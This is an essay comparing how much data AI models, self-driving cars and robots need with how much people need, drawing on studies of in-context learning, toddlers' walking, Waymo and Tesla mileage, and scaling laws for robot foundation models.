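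AI research is a less tidy test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains eight research problems, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and adapting pretrained models. The model or human expert being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one processor. The researchers recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each problem, and used the best expert attempt as the standard.

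If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Computing time limits how much a researcher can learn from experiments, though it is not a count of examples. Opus learned from the results in context, so this is evidence that efficient in-context learning extends beyond puzzle games.

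The problems were still easier to learn from than much real research, because every experiment got a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

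Learning games faster than people is not enough for a model to do ordinary office work to the standard expected of an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met that standard. Slow learning may not be the cause, since a model can also fail at such work through careless mistakes or missing information.

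### Skills trained into the weights

A model can use what it learns in context only while that information remains in the context, so developers use post-training to give every user's copy of a model the same skills. Patel sees the greatest inefficiency in post-training. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he describes experts who write sample answers, draw up grading criteria and explain their reasoning. Their subjects can be very narrow. For example, companies that supply this data advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times, whereas a student may do a textbook problem once or twice.

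Patel's figures describe how much data developers use, but he doesn't show how performance changes with less. Some skills need surprisingly little data. *Continually self-improving AI* describes a model with 32 billion parameters that became competitive at reasoning after training on 1,000 worked examples. The researchers chose these from a pool of 59,000 for their quality, variety and difficulty, and training on the whole pool gave no clear improvement over the 1,000. A model can't learn mathematics from 1,000 questions, so the thesis concludes that the ability was already in the pretrained weights and the examples only brought it out.

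Learning new knowledge takes much more data. In the same thesis, researchers tried to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and books. Training on such a small collection works badly, because models learn facts best from many different descriptions of them, and a small collection may mention a fact only once. So the researchers had GPT-4 write new passages about how the people, places and ideas in each text were related. The model's score on questions about the texts kept rising up to 455 million tokens of these passages. That is about 350 million words, well above the 200 million that Patel estimates a person hears and reads by adulthood.

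How much data post-training needs depends greatly on what the model already knows. Patel's hundreds of experts may be teaching both things the model already knows and things it doesn't. A pretrained model has read plenty of securities filings, but probably much less about how a lawyer decides what to leave out of them.

Patel also gives the best argument that this inefficiency may not matter commercially. A developer trains a skill once and every copy of the model has it, while each human beginner has to learn it again. Suppose 500 experts each spend 100 hours on a skill at $100 an hour, for a total of $5 million. That comes to half a cent per use if people use the skill a billion times, but $5,000 per use if they use it 1,000 times. The argument works for common tasks, such as drafting a standard contract, but not for a procedure that one small firm uses and changes every month. Patel accepts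 that some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems that developers can't prepare a model for.

### Why learning in context needs less data

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. A person can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in under ten minutes but needs years to become a lawyer, so any learner should need more data for law. A commercial product also has to be more reliable, because it must handle unusual requests from millions of people, while a model has to solve each game only once.

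The two ways of learning also get different amounts of information from each attempt. In context, a model can compare every new screen with its theory of the game. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, the reward carries 0.08 bits on average, and the first success takes an average of 100 attempts. Worked examples and detailed grading criteria carry much more information, which is a good reason to pay experts to write them.

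Training also changes the weights in many small steps, because a large change could damage other skills that depend on the same weights. In-context learning avoids this risk by using rule-finding methods that the model has already learned. Learning those methods took a lot of training, as it did for Lake and Baroni's network.

### Making in-context learning last

The simplest way to keep what a model has learned in context is to save notes. Frieder's agents write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts to files that remain available after the context fills up. This works well for a game that lasts a few hours. Over months of work, a model would have to find the right note among thousands, spend computation reading it each time, and avoid relying on wrong or outdated notes. Some skills, such as judging whether a paragraph reads well, are also hard to put into notes.

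The alternative is to train the lessons into the model's weights. A model could write practice material based on its own experience, much as GPT-4 wrote passages based on the 265 texts, and then train on it. Training on new material can erase older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Continually self-improving AI* reduces this by mixing the new material with some data of the kind used in the original pretraining. Frieder's system records exactly what its agents do, so that developers can use the records for later training.

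Researchers could test whether learning lasts by teaching a model a skill in context, clearing the context, and checking later whether the model still has both the new skill and its old ones. ARC-AGI-3 can't show this, because it averages the scores from separate games and doesn't measure whether a model does better on the fiftieth game than on the first. If a model could pass such a test after seeing only a few examples, it would be practical for developers to teach it even the small firm's changing procedure.

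## How much practice do physical skills take, for people and for machines?

People also need a lot of practice, at least for their first physical skills. Walking is the best-measured example. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012) reports that children aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. *Mini marathons*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS), gives daily totals of 14,208 steps and 102 falls, equal to six hours at those rates. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives a lower figure, about 9,000 steps a day.

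According to *The Impact of Different Periods of Walking Experience on Kinematic Gait Parameters*, a child's balance improves for up to six months after the first independent steps, and finer adjustments continue until about age seven. At the two daily estimates, six months of walking would include 1.6 to 2.6 million steps and 12,000 to 19,000 falls, in 700 to 1,100 hours of activity. *Development (of Walking)* (Adolph, Hoch and Cole, 2018) reports that children walk like young adults by age five to seven, which would take 13 to 31 million steps at the same daily rates.

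Stronger legs presumably explain some of the improvement, but practice matters too. Adolph and colleagues report that the number of days since a child began to walk predicts skill better than age or body size. In experiments, babies who practised upright stepping for a few minutes a day walked earlier. The practice is also extremely varied. Between 30 and 50 per cent of walking bouts last only one to three steps, 73 per cent of paths curve, and the ground may be carpet, linoleum, a slope or a stair. *Variety Wins* tested soccer-playing robots and found that such variety helps a learner.

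Toddlers are not particularly fast learners, even though they have some help from birth, when newborns held upright already move their legs alternately. People learn new physical skills impressively fast later, when they can build on skills they already have.

### Operating an unfamiliar robot

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that a person can learn to operate any humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control within hours. He cites no measurements. But in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) compares remote operation to puppetry and says it takes extensive skill and patience. Perhaps a beginner can pick up a towel on the first afternoon but needs much longer to fold it well enough for a robot to learn from the demonstration.

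The exact time matters less than what the operator can do. The operator uses the robot's own motors and grippers, so if the robot can fold a shirt under human control but not under its own program, its body is good enough for the task and the limitation is in the program.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the limits of the equipment people use to operate robots. Operators get no sense of touch and no feedback about force at the wrist, and they can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses that they are precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres. That is enough for towels and T-shirts, but the equipment probably limits the person as well when the task is fastening a small button.

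The operator's few hours of practice on the new task come after decades of using hands, so a quick start doesn't prove that people have a better way of learning. In a common set-up, the operator moves a second copy of the robot arm by hand and the robot copies the movement, so the task relies mostly on skills the operator already has.

### Counting miles

Driving is the usual example of a physical skill that people learn quickly and machines learn slowly. Patel estimates that a teenager needs 20 hours of practice. He argues that even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of life, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data.

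The companies' totals have grown quickly. Waymo had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By late October the total was over 300 million, according to the head of its parent company, Alphabet (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). Tesla's customers, who must supervise the car, had driven 10.1 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving software by May (Tesla North, *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving*, 2026). In November, Tesla gave a total of 27.5 billion kilometres, or about 17 billion miles, for its driver assistance (新浪汽车, *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里*, 2026). To reach that figure, the May total would have had to grow by about 38 million miles a day, compared with 28.8 million a day in May, so the November figure may include features other than Full Self-Driving.

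Waymo also reported one training set of about 500,000 hours of driving in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). The table compares these amounts with a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice and with 16 years of waking life, assuming 14 waking hours a day and an average driving speed of 30 miles an hour.

| Driving data | Miles | Hours | Multiple of 20 hours' practice | Multiple of 16 years awake |
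|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's 2025 training set | – | 500,000 | 25,000 | 6 |
| Waymo's driverless miles | 300 million | 10 million | 500,000 | 120 |
| Tesla's supervised miles | 17 billion | 570 million | 28 million | 7,000 |

Patel's figure of three to four orders of magnitude fits Tesla's total but not Waymo's. It would fit Waymo's if we added the company's tens of billions of miles of simulated driving, because every 10 billion miles adds 330 million hours. If we count only the training set, the gap is less than one order of magnitude.

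None of these numbers measures how much data a machine needs to learn to drive. Most of Waymo's driverless miles came after its cars could already drive, and Tesla's total doesn't show how many miles the company trained on. Having more miles also hasn't put Tesla ahead. In October it was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Its robotaxis have driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Tesla hasn't said whether people were supervising some of them (Kothari, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Waymo's cars have lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and detailed maps that the company describes as a "prior". Waymo's better sensors and priors may have helped it more than billions of extra miles would have.

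### What more driving data buys

In a 2025 study, Waymo trained transformers to predict how everyone on the road would move and to plan the car's own path. Performance improved as a power law in computation, as it does for language models, so each further gain takes more computation than the last. Waymo also tested whether a model can learn from the recorded driving of other road users. This is attractive because a car with good sensors records a demonstration by every driver it passes.

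*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a smaller study, trained models to imitate recorded driving and tested them in a simulator on new scenes. The models' collisions and other errors fell as the training set grew, but levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The Chinchilla formula predicts such a plateau for a model of fixed size. Another possible cause is that most new scenes resemble old ones, so one more ordinary junction teaches the model almost nothing.

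### Why driving takes so many miles

The first explanation, as with video games, is prior knowledge. A teenager already knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, while a network with random weights has no such knowledge. Developers can now build some of it into driving systems. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using models that combine vision and language to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

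Without such knowledge, learning to handle rare events takes a lot of driving. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, which makes a lifetime at most 900,000 miles. If an event happens once in 10 million miles, a person has less than a 9 per cent chance of encountering it in a lifetime, while Waymo's fleet has probably encountered it about 30 times. Yet we expect the person to cope the first time, using what he knows from outside driving.

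Most new drivers would understand a closed road without hundreds of examples, but Waymo's cars still got it wrong after 300 million miles. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the state then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective changes.

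Those cars do much better than people when measured by safety. Waymo reports that they have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is nowhere near that level. The average driver's learning curve flattens out before reaching it, so the ratio R(p) doesn't exist there.

Companies also need miles to test whether their cars meet the safety standard. If serious crashes happen at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm), which falls to 5 per cent when rm is about 3. So to be 95 per cent confident that such crashes happen less than once in 10 million miles, a company needs 30 million miles without one. For a rate ten times lower, it needs 300 million, which is roughly the total Waymo has driven. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that expanding robotaxi services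 should be "magnitudes safer" than people. He added that the software keeps changing, which makes old miles weaker evidence about today's cars. A teenager, by contrast, gets a licence after a short test, because the examiner can assume a lot about how people behave.

The LessWrong essay also points to the small computers in cars. Its author hopes a model could learn to drive from about two years of experience, but that model would need more than 16 terabytes of memory, over a thousand times what Tesla's onboard computer has. This seems the weakest of the explanations. A company could train the large model in a data centre and then distil it into a small one for the car, using as much simulated driving as it liked. Waymo already trains small models from larger ones. The onboard computer limits what the car can run, but it doesn't obviously affect how much real driving the large model needs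 to learn from. Byrnes also rejects this explanation.

### Why physical data is scarce

Cars record useful data whenever somebody drives them, but most other physical work leaves no such record. AI companies could collect text that people had spent thirty years putting on the internet for their own reasons, but no comparable collection of hand movements exists. To create one, someone has to perform each movement in front of equipment that can record it.

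To learn a movement, a robot needs data on the motor commands that produce it, which a video doesn't provide. These commands depend on the robot's body, so a recording from a robot with two long arms and pincers can't be used directly on a humanoid with five fingers. Goldberg describes how companies collect this data by having operators perform a task, such as folding a towel, over and over by remote control while the system records every joint. Factory robots work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, and most of it would be repetitions of the same weld.

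Goldberg calls the shortage of robot data a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of recordings he knew of from remotely controlled robots contained about one year of robot time, and teams had collected it in under a year. At that rate, he calculates, collecting as much robot data as the model was trained on would take 100,000 years.

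The first number is about right. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through 13 trillion words in that time, or about 17 trillion tokens. But measuring in years leaves out several things.

The comparison depends partly on how much information an hour contains. At about four characters a token, 17 trillion tokens of plain text take up about 68 terabytes. A year of ordinary compressed video from one camera, at a megabyte a second, takes up about 32 terabytes. Most of the gap disappears when the data is measured in bytes, just as LeCun's comparison between a child and a language model depended on the choice of unit. But much of the video is repetitive, so counting bytes overstates the robot's data as much as counting years overstates the chatbot's.

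The number of years recorded also doesn't measure how varied the data is. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, has collected 22 years of data from robots that sort packages, far more than the one-year collection. But a robot can't learn to cook from data on sorting parcels, even 100 million of them.

The projection assumes that data collection never speeds up, but it already has. Scale AI gathered over 100,000 hours of data, or more than 11 years' worth, within a single year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. If one year's worth were collected in the first year and the amount doubled every year after that, the total would pass 100,000 years in 17 years. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to wait 100,000 years, and he wants companies to combine learning with conventional engineering so that robots can start doing useful tasks soon and collect data while they work.

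Most importantly, the estimate assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, although a person needs far less. By sixteen, a person has been awake for the equivalent of a little over nine years of continuous recording, so Goldberg's one-year collection was within a factor of ten of a teenager's experience in length, and Scale AI's is longer. The teenager's experience is much richer, since it includes touch and the results of her own actions. Still, if a robot could learn from its recordings as well as she learns from life, it would need only better data and a few more years of it. So although Goldberg's 100,000 years is a good measure of how far robotics lags behind language in data, it is a poor estimate of how much data dexterity requires.

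### Is touch the missing data?

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, thinks many companies are collecting the wrong data, because video doesn't record the signals from a hand's touch receptors. He cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip.

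Brooks supports this by arguing that machine learning succeeded in speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling because people already knew how to capture and store the data. Engineers had spent a century working out which parts of a sound a telephone must preserve for a listener to understand it, and writing had already divided language into symbols. There is no such tradition for touch. Nobody can record what a hand feels and play it back to someone else, so we don't know which parts of the signal matter.

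If he is right, more video won't solve the problem. A glass held firmly and a glass about to slip can look identical but call for different actions. Like the delivery robot that ignores its battery level, a model given only images has to treat the two cases alike, however many examples it trains on.

The robot makers Figure and Tesla are trying to teach robots from video instead. Figure argues that a humanoid sees and moves much as we do, so it can learn directly from everyday videos of people. Tesla has workers wear five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up. Christian Hubicki, a roboticist whom Brooks quotes, thinks the multiple angles probably capture small details such as the positions of the finger joints.

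In the match experiment, the woman did light the match, which suggests that sight and the remaining senses in her hand and arm are enough for a slow, clumsy version of the task. But she had a lifetime of experience with touch, which a robot trained on video lacks. Remote operators fold laundry with almost no touch feedback, so much useful work may not need it. Brooks's argument is strongest for handling small, slippery or fragile things, and for work at human speed.

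Researchers can also start to collect the missing data. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand. The robot's fingers move with the person's and record each contact with touch sensors, and the person feels some of the force at the joints. Brooks considers this progress, but still a long way from human touch. He also thinks robots may be learning the wrong thing, because they learn to map each moment's sensor readings to an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

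### Years of practice in an afternoon

Walking robots have largely avoided the data shortage by practising in simulation. Developers build a virtual copy of the robot and reward it for moving forward without falling. They often vary the ground's friction and the robot's weight during training, so that the real robot won't be too different from the simulated versions.

Poor sample efficiency matters little when practice can be simulated, because many copies of a robot can practise at once. Suppose a computer runs 4,000 virtual robots side by side at the speed of real life. Together they get 4,000 hours of practice every hour, so they would match a toddler's first 1,100 hours of practice in about 17 minutes. A method that needed a hundred times as much practice as the toddler would finish in a little over a day.

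Goldberg agrees that this works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but says that robots trained this way often fail when they handle real objects. One reason is that walking depends mostly on the robot's own body, which its builders have measured, and on the ground, which hardly moves. If a foot lands slightly wrong, the robot can often recover with the next step. A robot hand has to handle thousands of objects that nobody has measured. Its fingers press on edges and surfaces that bend a little, and the friction changes with tiny irregularities in the material. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

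Driving is easier to simulate in this respect, because a good driver avoids contact with almost everything. The difficulty is simulating how other people behave. Waymo found that replaying recorded traffic was not enough, because recorded cars don't react when its own car brakes or swerves. It now simulates drivers who react.

A simulator for robot hands would have to reproduce the contact between the hand and every object it might pick up. Goldberg calls this a grand challenge for the field. Until someone solves it, developers can't simulate years of reliable practice for hands as they can for legs, so much of the data has to come from real robots handling real objects.

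## Does more robot data bring steady improvement?

In 2025, the largest set of recordings of remotely controlled robots that Goldberg knew of held about one year of robot time. By August 2026, Dyna Robotics had trained a robot model on more than a million hours (about 114 years) of video of people using their hands. Robots' average success rate has risen with almost every increase in data that researchers have tested. But it usually rises by a roughly fixed number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in data, so further gains soon become expensive. The most impressive results also depend a lot on things other than data.

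### How a robot learns from recordings

A robot foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on many recordings of people or robots handling things, and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. Each recording pairs camera images with the movements of a hand or gripper, and usually with a description in words. During training, the model sees the current images and an instruction and predicts the next short run of movements. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, often measured as

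error = average of (predicted movement − recorded movement)²

This resembles how a language model learns to predict the next token, but several movements may be equally good. A person can reach around a bottle on the left or the right, and a model that minimises squared error will predict the average of the two and hit the bottle. Many current models therefore start from random noise and turn it into a movement in a few steps, much as image generators produce pictures, which lets them produce a movement that passes on one side.

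*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes how the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained a robot model. The developers started with a model that could already interpret pictures and text, so it could recognize a shoe, for example. They pretrained it on over 100,000 hours of recordings that people had made with hand-held grippers. Labelling the recordings by hand would have taken too long, so the developers used another AI model to describe what changed in each clip, which took about two weeks.

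After this stage, the model could predict how a hand-held gripper should move, but it had never controlled a robot. Post-training on another 10,000 hours of data, mostly from Xiaomi's own robots, taught it to move robot arms and follow ordinary commands. The developers taught it further tasks, such as refilling a printer, by training it on recordings of each one. It succeeded in 75 per cent of trials on four new tasks, with an average of less than 10 hours of recordings per task, compared with 40 per cent for π0.5, an earlier robot foundation model. Its lifetime data, in the terms used for people and language models, was about 110,000 hours, and its new-task data averaged less than 10 hours per task.

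### What the recordings leave out

Remote operation records exactly the commands that the robot's motors need. But every hour of data takes an hour of a robot's and an operator's time, and operators tend to move slowly because they can feel little of what the robot touches. The recordings also tend to cover few tasks and places. For an earlier model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 338 hours of remote operation for taking Lego apart and 400 hours for folding towels.

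Hand-held grippers are cheaper, and people can take them into any kitchen. The robot can use the same kind of gripper, so its movements match the recordings fairly well. In a common design, software works out the gripper's path from its camera's pictures, but this tracking can fail near blank walls or when a large object blocks the view. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) had to discard about a tenth of their demonstrations and avoided tasks like opening drawers.

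Video from head-mounted cameras is the easiest to collect in bulk and shows whole hands at work. But it contains no motor commands, so software must estimate the hand's position from the images, often inaccurately. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 104,000 hours of such video and kept 50,000 after removing clips with unreliable tracking, badly framed hands or long idle periods.

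They also tested whether the hand movements matter. A model that learned only to predict the next images in 1,000 hours of video succeeded in about 13 per cent of simulated tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds, and further training on the video barely helped. A model that also learned to predict hand movements for half of the video reached 40 per cent. So a model needs a reasonable estimate of how people's hands moved as well as video of them working.

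Training on robot data helps bridge the remaining difference between human hands and robots. *Motus2* (2026) tested a robot adapted to five delicate tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb. The robot never succeeded without pretraining on human video. It succeeded in 51 per cent of trials with that pretraining, and in 84 per cent when the developers also trained it on robot data before the final adaptation. None of these methods normally records touch, which Brooks considers essential for dexterity.

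### Variety matters more than repetition

Before companies collected data on this scale, Lin and colleagues tested which kinds of extra data help. People used hand-held grippers to demonstrate two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers separately varied the objects, the places and the number of demonstrations, training a new model each time. They then scored each model on a robot, using objects or places that were not in its training data.

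Varying the training objects quickly improved results. With eight training objects, the robot earned about 80 per cent of the available points on new objects. New places were harder. After training in eight places, the robot scored 60 to 69 per cent in new ones.

Spreading the same amount of data across more places and objects made a large difference. A robot trained on about 230 demonstrations of pouring from two places, each with its own objects, scored 16 per cent of the points in new places with new objects. With the same number of demonstrations from eight places, it scored 69 per cent. Adding more demonstrations from the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places, the pouring score was 78 per cent after 800 demonstrations and 73 per cent after 6,400.

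Lin and colleagues therefore recommended collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with different objects in each. Four people following this plan collected enough data in one afternoon to teach a robot to fold towels and unplug chargers. In new places, the robot succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials with towels and 90 per cent with chargers. Kemp and colleagues' simulated learner likewise did best when it saw a few marbles from each of many bags.

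The same holds for larger collections. Ma and colleagues compared two ways of cutting down a 5,000-hour collection of human video. One kept all 2,288 tasks and shortened the time spent on each, while the other dropped tasks, leaving only 62 in the 100-hour version. Their fitted lines imply that 100 hours of video prepared a robot better when it covered all the tasks than when it covered only 62.

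### Five childhoods of practice

The start-up Generalist AI was one of the first companies to train on hundreds of thousands of hours. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained models on different shares of this data, adapted each to 16 sets of tasks, and fitted the results with a power law:

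L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error in predicting movements on a set of tasks, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. The larger α is, the faster the error falls. The law held only for large enough models. Those with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept learning.

Its successor, GEN-1, was pretrained on half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore while they worked, with no robot data. According to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), the company then adapted it to each task with about one hour of robot data. GEN-1 succeeded in 99 per cent of trials on average, compared with 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 19 per cent for models with no pretraining. The tasks included folding T-shirts, packing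 phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. By comparison, Xiaomi had collected 400 hours of data for folding towels.

GEN-1 trained on about half a million hours of experience. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 105,000 hours by the age of 18, so GEN-1 had about five times as much. For language, the equivalent ratio is around 100,000 to one. By this measure, the gap in lifetime data between machines and people is much smaller for physical skills than for language.

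This comparison makes GEN-1 look somewhat better than it is. Nearly all of its hours show someone handling things, while children spend much of their time listening, walking or sitting still. If a child handles objects for a third of her waking hours, GEN-1 had about 14 childhoods of practice. More importantly, an eighteen-year-old can do thousands of jobs with her hands, while the 99 per cent comes from a few tasks, each with its own hour of extra training. The two have not reached the same level, so the ratio of five doesn't measure sample efficiency.

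### A fixed gain for each tenfold increase

GEN-1 also used more computation than GEN-0, new training methods, and trial-and-error learning, so comparing the two can't show how much the extra data helped. Experiments that vary the pretraining data but keep most of the training setup the same are more informative.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models at NVIDIA on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video. The models' error in predicting hand movements fell by almost exactly the same amount each time the hours doubled. The researchers then adapted each model to difficult tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap, using at most 100 robot demonstrations per task. The average score for completing the tasks rose steadily with the amount of video.

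Xiaomi's scaling test used only 20,000 of its 100,000 hours of data because of the cost of computation. The robot attempted four household jobs, such as putting away shoes, in rooms it had not seen. It succeeded in 26 per cent of trials without pretraining on movements, 53 per cent with 2,500 hours and 75 per cent with all 20,000. The last doubling of the data added 6 percentage points.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, reports a broader test. A robot tried 100 short tasks ten times each, in unfamiliar surroundings and without being adapted to any of them. The success rate rose from 17.1 per cent with 300 hours of data to 22.6 with 1,200, 27.3 with 5,000 and 44.1 with 30,000. These hours cover only the last stage of training, and all four models started from parts already trained on tens of thousands of hours of data.

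The largest range comes from Dyna's model, DYNA-2. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, by topicqueue, reports that Dyna pretrained it on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of human video. After further training on robot data, it scored 20, 28, 45 and 53 per cent, respectively, across 14 tasks.

| Experiment | Hours compared | Success or score | Points gained per tenfold increase |
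|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, new rooms | 2,500 to 20,000 | 53% to 75% | 24 |
| *GE-Act 2.0*, new surroundings | 300 to 30,000 | 17% to 44% | 14 |
| DYNA-2, 14 tasks | 1,000 to 1 million | 20% to 53% | 11 |
| Ma and colleagues, simulation, new backgrounds | 100 to 50,000 | 49% to 73% | 9 |
| The same, with clutter, lighting and table height also changed | 100 to 50,000 | 22% to 43% | 8 |
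| The same, familiar scene | 100 to 50,000 | 87–89% throughout | about 0 |

The tasks differ too much to compare one company's gain with another's, but in general, more data keeps helping when the surroundings change, at least up to a million hours. It does little for a scene that the robot's own demonstrations already cover.

A fixed gain per tenfold increase is encouraging, but each further gain requires ten times as much video. In the hardest simulated condition, a straight line through the first and last results, with hours on a logarithmic scale, would reach 100 per cent at about 800 billion hours, or 7.5 million childhoods. The line would certainly bend before then, and nobody will collect that much video. Better methods can raise scores without more video. Ma and colleagues also report a finished model that scored 69 per cent in this kind of test after pretraining on the same 50,000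 hours. Gaining as many points by following the line would take nearly 2,000 times as much video.

A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in performance on individual tasks. When trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, DYNA-2 never managed to turn a key in a lockbox, but with a million hours it succeeded 90 per cent of the time. A company that needs a robot for one particular job may therefore learn little from the average trend.

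Pretraining also reduces the amount of data a robot needs to learn a new task. In the simulated scenes with new backgrounds, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video did better with 5 robot demonstrations per task than a model without that pretraining did with 50.

### How much data would halve the error?

If error follows a power law with exponent α, then multiplying the data by a factor f divides the error by f^α. Halving the error therefore takes

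f = 2^(1/α)

times as much data. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, list exponents from earlier studies. Those from Lin and colleagues range from 0.446 to 0.844. The error here is the share of points the robot failed to earn, and the data is the number of different objects or places. At these values, halving the error takes between 4.7 and 2.3 times as much variety.

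For language models, Sartor and Thompson cite an exponent of 0.076 from 2020, which would require about 9,100 times as much text to halve the error. They conclude that robots improve much faster with scale than language models do. But the 2020 formula has no term for the part of the error that no model can remove. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, about 6.7 times as much text halves the part of the error that more text can remove. This suggests that robots don't have an unusually favourable scaling law. The measures also differ, since the robot studies count places and points, while the language-model studies count tokens and prediction errors.

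The same exponents give a rough check on how much of GEN-1's improvement came from more data. GEN-1 had 1.85 times as much data as GEN-0. If failures fell as they did for Lin and colleagues, this increase would cut GEN-0's failure rate from 36 per cent to between 21 and 27 per cent, but GEN-1's was 1 per cent. Although the exponents come from small experiments on two tasks, the difference is so large that most of the improvement probably came from the company's other changes.

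### Why prediction error is a poor guide to success

Several of the smoothest scaling laws, including those for GEN-0 and EgoScale, describe how well a model predicts recorded movements. This is convenient to measure because it needs no robot. But the average error counts every moment equally, even though a one-centimetre error that hardly matters in mid-air can knock over a glass at the moment of contact. The recordings also show what happened after a person's movements, so a robot that makes its own mistake may face a situation that no recording contains.

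Lin and colleagues found cases where a model with a larger prediction error performed better on the real robot. Their pouring model scored 72 per cent when trained in a way that gave an error of 0.0049, and 90 per cent when trained in a way that gave an error of 0.006. In *IronMind* (2026), prediction error fell steadily as the data grew from 250 to 10,000 hours. Over the same range, a measure of the hand's progress towards its target rose from 15 to 45 per cent, which is still far from a grasp.

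Prediction error can still be useful within one project. Zheng and colleagues found that it closely tracked their robot's performance, and *UniWAM* (2026) reports the same for another model. It is most reliable when only the amount of data changes, and less reliable for comparing training methods.

### What 99 per cent means over a working day

GEN-1 packs a phone into a case in 15.5 seconds. At that speed, a robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time fails about once every 26 minutes, or 19 times in an eight-hour shift. To have a 90 per cent chance of finishing a shift without a failure, it would have to fail no more than about once in 18,000 attempts. If Lin and colleagues' exponents hold, cutting the failure rate by that factor of 176 would take at least 450 times as much variety in the data.

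Errors also add up over long jobs, as they do for language models. If tidying a kitchen takes 50 actions, a robot that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time finishes without a mistake in 61 per cent of attempts. At GE-Act 2.0's average of 44 per cent, a robot would get five actions in a row right less than 2 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that each attempt is independent and every failure is final, but GEN-1 can recover from some mistakes. When someone knocked a washer out of position in its grip, it could put the washer down and pick it up again. A robot that notices it has dropped a T-shirt loses only a few seconds, but it can't recover from dropping a glass that breaks.

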